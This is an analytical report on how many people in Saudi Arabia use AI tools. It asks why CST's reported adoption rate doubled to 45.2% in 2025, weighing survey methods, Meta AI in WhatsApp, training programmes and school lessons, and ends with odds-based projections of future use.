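Saudi Arabia was above the world average in Microsoft's series, at 23.7% against 15.1%, so the press was right about its lead, although the reasoning was wrong. Much of that lead comes from internet access. Misra and colleagues give an average of 17% for the 111 countries with enough data for their estimate. When they count only people who are online, the average is 23% for the 15 least connected countries and 20% for the other 96. Saudi Arabia stays at 23.7% either way, so its lead shrinks from about 7 points to between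 1 and 4.

### What could explain the gap between 45.2% and 26.2%?

Microsoft's two estimates for 2025 average about 25%, which is 20 points below CST's figure. Counting only internet users does not reduce the gap. Limiting CST's figure to ages 15 to 64 would change it very little, because it would remove both some children, who use AI more than average, and some older people, who use it much less.

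CST's mix of respondents could explain about a quarter of the gap, because Saudi citizens seem to have made up about 76% of them but are only half of the population. If foreign residents are 20 points less likely to use AI, as GASTAT's shopping figures would suggest, the rates would be about 50% for Saudis and 30% for foreigners, and a representative sample would give 40% instead of 45.2%. A smaller difference between the two groups would explain less of the gap.

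That leaves about 15 points. Some of this is probably phone use that Microsoft's method misses, and some may come from the wording of CST's question. Surveys can also exaggerate use when people falsely claim to have used a widely discussed technology. The sizes of these effects in Saudi Arabia are unknown.

The difference in growth is harder to explain than the difference in level. If a method always missed half of users, its figure would be too low but would still double when actual use doubled. Deloitte's and Microsoft's figures fit this pattern, since Deloitte's Saudi rate was about twice Microsoft's in both 2025 and 2026, and both rose by roughly a third. CST's 2025 figure also fits fairly well, at 1.8 times Microsoft's average for the year.

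CST's figure was 1.8 times Microsoft's in 2025, but the ratio appears to have been much smaller in 2024. Microsoft has not published a separate Saudi estimate for 2024, but its report on 2025 estimates that the number of users worldwide grew 35% between October 2024 and the second half of 2025. If Saudi Arabia grew at the same pace, its share in October 2024 was about 19%, and CST's 21.5% is only 1.1 times that. If the ratio had been 1.8 in 2024 too, CST would have found about 35% that year, and the rise to 45.2% would have been about 10 points instead of 23.7.

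This calculation does not show that the 21.5% was wrong. Saudi Arabia may have grown much faster than the world in early 2025, and CST may have done its 2024 interviews well before October. Most new users in 2025 may also have used AI only on their phones. Microsoft assumes that the relationship between phone and computer use stays stable, so it would have missed much of that growth. Monthly figures for AI app users in the kingdom in 2024 and 2025 would help show whether this happened.

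## Why did reported use double in one year?

CST reports that AI use rose but does not identify the causes, and no one else has established them. Use probably rose mainly because chatbots became better and easier to reach for almost everyone at once, partly through an AI assistant that became available in WhatsApp in February 2025. Saudi school lessons and training programmes probably contributed much less. A change in CST's survey may also account for part of the rise.

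### The official account

CST wrote in its July 2026 announcement that the 45.2% demonstrates "strong engagement with emerging technologies", which describes the result without explaining it. CST mentions progress in connectivity, service quality and infrastructure in its overview of the edition but does not link any of these to AI use.

SPA gave a fuller explanation in August. Asharq Al-Awsat's version attributed the growth to the development of the kingdom's digital environment, supported by government and regulatory efforts to adopt best practices and keep pace with technological change. Okaz's version also cited efforts to encourage innovation and raise "technical readiness", and attributed the explanation to CST's report. Both articles noted that Saudi Arabia came first in a 2025 ITU digital readiness ranking. In July, Okaz had taken the AI figure as a sign of how quickly Saudi society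 keeps up with new technology.

Other accounts give more weight to investment and support for Arabic. Arab News linked the rise to investment in digital infrastructure, technology and AI skills. In El Watan's *AI adoption rates rise among internet users in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a correspondent for the Egyptian channel Al Qahera News credited Saudi investment, better infrastructure, and apps and initiatives that support Arabic.

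Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Prepares for the AI Age by Building National Talent* gives the broadest explanation, reporting that experts attribute the growth to training, digital infrastructure, widespread internet access and the growing availability of AI apps. The two experts it quotes by name, a computing professor and the head of a technology company, discuss the economic benefits of training, not the reasons for the rise.

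These accounts reasonably explain why AI tools could spread easily in Saudi Arabia, but they don't explain as well why use doubled in one particular year. In 2025, Zawya published nearly the same explanation for the 21.5% figure, citing technological awareness and the expansion of digital infrastructure. If the same process was at work in both years, something must have made it much faster in the second.

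Public readiness is also a circular explanation if the main evidence for it is that many people use AI. A separate measure, such as a digital skills test from before 2025, would avoid this problem.

### Which changes came in time?

Only changes that began before CST finished its interviews for 2025 could have contributed to the rise. The table lists the main possible causes by start date. SAMAI is a free national course on AI, Meta AI is the assistant inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, and Gemini Pro is a paid plan for Google's chatbot.

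| Change | Start | Time in effect during 2025 | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 2020 | all year | the whole country |
| SAMAI | September 2024 | all year | Saudi citizens |
| Meta AI in Arabic | 2 February 2025 | up to 11 months | users of Meta's apps |
| AI lessons at all school levels | late August 2025 | about 4 months | pupils at public schools |
| HUMAIN Chat | 25 August 2025 | about 4 months | anyone with the app |
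| Free year of Gemini Pro | 7 September 2025 | almost 4 months | university students over 18 |
| Year of Artificial Intelligence | 10 March 2026 | none | the whole country |

CST has not published its interview dates. If it interviewed people before late August, the school lessons, HUMAIN's app and the Gemini offer had no effect on the 45.2%.

The Year of Artificial Intelligence cannot explain any of the rise. According to Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'* (2026), the cabinet approved it on 10 March 2026, more than two months after the measured year ended.

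Two other programmes came too late to explain the rise. At the LEAP technology conference in 2026, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT, 2026) and Google announced that one million university students would get Gemini free for a year. The education ministry's 50 extra teaching units on AI are for the 2026–27 school year, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia adds 50 AI units to curriculum* (2026). Both programmes could affect CST's figure for 2026.

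The national strategy has the opposite problem, because it began four years before CST's first AI figure. Arab News lists its 2030 targets as a top-15 world ranking in AI, more than 20,000 specialists, $20 billion of investment and over 300 start-ups, none of which concerns how many ordinary people use a chatbot.

### Better chatbots, and one inside WhatsApp

People had more and better free chatbots to choose from in 2025. DeepSeek, which released a new model in January, entered the list of most-downloaded AI apps in Saudi Arabia that year in third place. Free access alone cannot explain the jump in use, because ChatGPT has had a free version since its release in 2022.

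Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that advanced uses, such as coding and content creation, had levelled off among Saudi consumers while overall AI use kept growing. This fits a rise driven by people who want quick answers to everyday questions, which they can get without training.

The timing of Meta AI's launch fits the rise, and it could reach far more people than any Saudi programme. Meta launched it in the Middle East and North Africa on 2 February 2025 and rolled it out gradually, according to Arab News' *Meta AI launches in Middle East, extends support for Arabic language* (2025). Meta (2025) announced that people in ten countries, including Saudi Arabia, could use it in Arabic on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. It could write text and create images from the start.

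CST found in 2024 that 92.2% of internet users in the kingdom used WhatsApp, so nearly everyone received the assistant in an app they already had. If, hypothetically, one in ten WhatsApp users tried Meta AI in 2025 and had not used any AI tool before, that alone would add about 9 percentage points to CST's figure. The true share is unknown, because Meta announced only that "millions" of people across the ten countries had access.

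Most internet users aged 60 to 74 are on WhatsApp and so have access to its AI assistant, but few of them reported using AI tools in 2025. Most of them either ignored the assistant or used it without thinking of it as an AI tool.

Meta AI might also help explain why Microsoft found a much slower rise than CST, because Microsoft's data do not directly capture use inside WhatsApp.

The effect of AI tools' improved Arabic is harder to isolate. Better Arabic should have helped people who are not comfortable in English, so AI use should have risen faster among Arabic speakers than among the kingdom's many residents from South Asia. This can't be checked because CST has published no rates by language or nationality. HUMAIN's Arabic chatbot cannot have been a main cause, since it came out in late August and ranked only tenth by downloads.

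Growth at the worldwide rate would also have produced a smaller rise than the one CST reported. Microsoft estimated that the number of AI users worldwide grew by 35% in roughly a year. At that pace, the Saudi rate would have gone from 21.5% to about 29%, an increase only a third as large as the reported one. Saudi Arabia may have outpaced the world because almost everyone there is online and because Meta's assistant had only just become available in Arabic, but this is a guess. Either use grew unusually fast in the kingdom, or the way CST measured it added to the reported rise.

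### Internet access and infrastructure

Near-universal internet access allowed the rise but did not trigger it, since almost everyone was already online in 2024.

Mobile 5G networks covered 86% of the population in 2025, up from 65% in 2024, according to MCIT's annual report for 2025. This rise of 21 percentage points is close to the 23.7-point rise in AI use, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because 4G is more than fast enough for a chatbot and had 99% coverage for the third year in a row.

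Faster networks matter more for data-heavy uses such as making videos. But only about a quarter of AI users in Saudi Arabia make images, videos or presentations with the tools, and some of them would manage well on 4G.

Measures of mobile internet changed much less than AI use did. The median download speed rose by about 6%. Average mobile data use rose by about 10%, from 48 gigabytes per person a month in CST's announcement for 2024 to 53 in its announcement for 2025.

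National investment is even less directly connected to people's decisions to use a chatbot. MCIT reports that the capacity of the kingdom's data centres grew by half in 2025, from 290.5 to 440.3 megawatts, and that AI attracted 8.3 billion riyals ($2.2 billion) of investment. But foreign companies make the most popular chatbots and can serve Saudi users from data centres abroad. The ministry also counted 17 new AI applications developed in the kingdom that year, bringing the total to 58. HUMAIN's app is the only Saudi one known to have reached the ten most downloaded.

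Investment may have helped indirectly by keeping AI in the news and making people curious about it. This effect would be very difficult to measure or to separate from the effect of the worldwide attention AI received anyway.

### AI lessons in schools and universities

The National Curriculum Center announced the new AI curriculum for schools in July 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia to introduce AI curriculum across all school levels starting 2025*, 2025). Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia launches AI curriculum for six million school students this year* (2025) reported on 24 August that more than six million public school pupils were due to study it from the start of the 2025–26 school year. According to MCIT, 100% of schools adopted the AI course in 2025.

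The lessons could not have raised CST's figure as much as the number of pupils suggests. Many of the six million are under ten, and CST does not appear to survey children that young. The lessons had also run for at most four months by the end of the year. Pupils can learn how AI works without using a chatbot, and some may use one every day for homework regardless of the lessons.

The gains by age group are a stronger test of whether school lessons were the main cause. Use at least doubled in every age group, and it rose almost as much among people in their thirties (25.4 percentage points) as among those aged 10 to 19 (27.0 points). If school lessons had been the main cause, the younger group should have gained far more than everyone else. Even if lessons caused all of that group's gain, they would explain less than a fifth of the national rise.

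The lessons may still have had an effect. Without them, teenagers might have gained less than people in their thirties did. Children may also have shown their parents how to use a chatbot, which would spread the effect of the lessons to older groups.

Several narrow programmes may also have each raised use in a different age group, with lessons for pupils, free offers for students and courses for employees. The even pattern would then be a coincidence. One broad cause is a simpler explanation, but the age figures cannot show that it is right.

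Some AI teaching began before the new curriculum. More than 570,000 students learned about AI in preparation for a national programming and AI competition that started in 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *SDAIA's SAMAI initiative trains 330,000 Saudis in AI* (2025). The 21.5% reported for 2024 should already include any early effect of this teaching.

Universities have added courses as well. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 79% of Saudi universities teach AI and that more than 30 require all their students to take it. The article does not give start dates for these courses, so it is unclear whether they expanded around the time reported use doubled.

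In *Empowering the next generation*, Nakache (2025) announced on 7 September that Google would give university students over 18 in Saudi Arabia and Egypt free access to Gemini Pro for 12 months if they signed up before 3 November. The plan included a more capable model, a research assistant, a video generator and a mode that guides students through a problem instead of just giving the answer. Nakache, who runs Google's business in the region, expected the offer to help "thousands" of students but gave no separate number for Saudi Arabia.

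The offer probably had a small effect on the adoption rate. A basic version of Gemini was already free, and CST counts free and paying users alike, so the offer could raise the rate only by attracting students who had not used any AI tool. The rate among people in their twenties, the age group with the most university students, rose just 3 points more than the rate among people in their thirties, which is a rough guide to how much student-only programmes could have added in that group.

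Phone companies in some countries give their customers AI subscriptions, which could bring AI tools to many more people. It is unclear whether any Saudi operator did so in 2025.

### One million Saudis trained in AI

SAMAI, short for "One Million Saudis in AI", is the largest programme whose timing fits the increase. *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, dates SAMAI's launch to September 2024. The state data and AI authority, SDAIA, runs the programme with the education and labour ministries.

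The programme grew quickly during 2025. SDAIA's president announced at a forum that year that the programme had trained 334,000 people, partly because of a recruitment drive, Middle East AI News reported. By late August, more than half a million citizens had registered, according to Saudi Gazette. In November, Arab News' *More than 1 million Saudis trained in AI via SAMAI initiative* (2025) reported that the programme had passed its target.

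The course is free, online and in Arabic, and covers the origins of AI, its everyday uses, ethics and practical tools. Arab News also reports that it attracted 1.2 million participants in less than a year, though the November announcement came about 14 months after the launch. The Saudi Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration* describes over one million citizens as trained and certified, but later describes more than one million as registered. People who register for a free online course often do not finish it.

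Fast Company Middle East's *SDAIA’s AI training reaches one million Saudis, with women making up 52%* puts the trainees at about 9% of the working-age population. (Arab News misreported this as 9% of the trainees being working-age Saudis with certificates.) A programme of that size could have had a noticeable effect, but it is small next to the growth in AI use, since about 7 million more people used AI tools in 2025 than in 2024 if CST's respondents are representative of the population.

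If all one million trainees had started using AI tools in 2025 because of the course, they would make up one in seven of the new users and account for about 3 points of the 23.7-point rise. SAMAI is open only to citizens, who seem to be overrepresented among CST's respondents, so its effect on the published figure could be larger, up to about 5 points.

The real effect must be much smaller. People who sign up for an AI course are more likely than others to use a chatbot already, and many of the rest would have started without the course. Some trainees finished in 2024, or after CST had finished its interviews. But trainees may have introduced relatives and colleagues to the tools, which this calculation leaves out.

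According to the Saudi Ministry of Education, 70% of the course's participants had jobs and 30% were students. If the course changed habits, AI use at work should have risen, but CST has no 2024 figure for work use to compare with 2025's.

MCIT also ran activities to raise digital awareness. A total of 1,063,439 people had taken part by the end of 2025, just above the target of 1,060,000. The activities covered digital technology in general, and some participants may also have taken the SAMAI course.

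### Could a change in the survey explain the rise?

The causes with a known size do not account for the full rise. Growth at the worldwide pace would account for about 7.5 points, SAMAI for at most 5, and school lessons for at most 4.5. The total of about 17 points is too high, because the last two figures are unrealistically high and some people are counted more than once. That leaves at least 7 points unexplained. Unusually fast uptake of chatbots in Saudi Arabia could explain them, and so could a change in what CST measured.

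The even rise across age groups is evidence against causes that affect only some groups, but it doesn't help distinguish a real increase in use across all groups from a change in the survey. If CST asked about current use in 2024 and about any past use in 2025, the reported rate would rise among young and old, men and women, and in every region.

CST may have changed its survey between the two years. A few of its other results shifted in ways that are hard to believe, such as the 10-point fall in internet use at home. CST also worded the two announcements differently, writing that 21.5% of internet users "use various types of AI tools" for 2024 but giving an "adoption rate" for 2025. An adoption rate may include people who tried a tool once, but CST may just have chosen a different phrase for the same question.

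Deloitte (2025) surveyed consumers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025 and reported the share "having used" generative AI tools, which suggests that a single try counted. Its Saudi result for that year closely matches CST's, which supports the 45.2% as a measure of how many people had tried AI tools. The match does not show that the 21.5% for 2024 measured the same thing.

Training programmes could also have raised reported use without changing what people do, if they taught people that apps they already used, such as phone assistants, count as AI.

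A change in measurement may well explain part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For that, actual use would have had to stay flat in a year when AI use grew worldwide, Microsoft's estimate for Saudi Arabia rose, and Meta added a chatbot to the country's most popular messaging app.

### What would another year like this look like?

The rate of AI use can double only once more, from 45.2% to about 90%, because another doubling after that would exceed 100%. Growth has to slow as the number of people who have not yet started using AI shrinks.

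Odds are a better way to extend the trend because they take this limit into account. The odds of use are the share of users divided by the share of non-users:

- 2024: 21.5 ÷ 78.5 = 0.27, or 27 users for every 100 non-users
- 2025: 45.2 ÷ 54.8 = 0.82, or 82 users for every 100 non-users

The odds therefore tripled in a year. A second threefold rise would bring them to about 2.47, or 247 users for every 100 non-users. To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves:

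2.47 ÷ (1 + 2.47) = 71%

If the odds of use grew by the same factor again, the rate would rise by about 26 points in the second year, to 71%, rather than doubling to 90%. In a third year it would rise by only about 17 points, because fewer non-users would be left.

The odds might grow steadily if people mostly start using AI tools after seeing someone else use them. The share of people who use them would then grow slowly at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest when about half of people are users, and slowly again when few non-users remain. In the simplest model of this kind, the odds multiply by the same factor every year. In practice, adoption of a technology often stops short of 100% because some people never want it.

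The 71% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it rests on only two figures and a change in the survey may have inflated the growth between them. If such a change accounted for 10 of the 23.7 points, the odds of use only doubled, and another doubling from 45.2% would give about 62%.

Deloitte's surveys also suggest slower growth. Its Saudi rate rose from 49% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, so the odds doubled, from 0.96 to 1.94. If the odds for CST's figure also doubled, it would reach about 62% in 2026.

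Even if the odds of using AI tools tripled again, most older people would not use them. The rate would rise from 55.7% to 79% among people in their twenties, but only from 14.8% to 34% among those aged 60 to 74.
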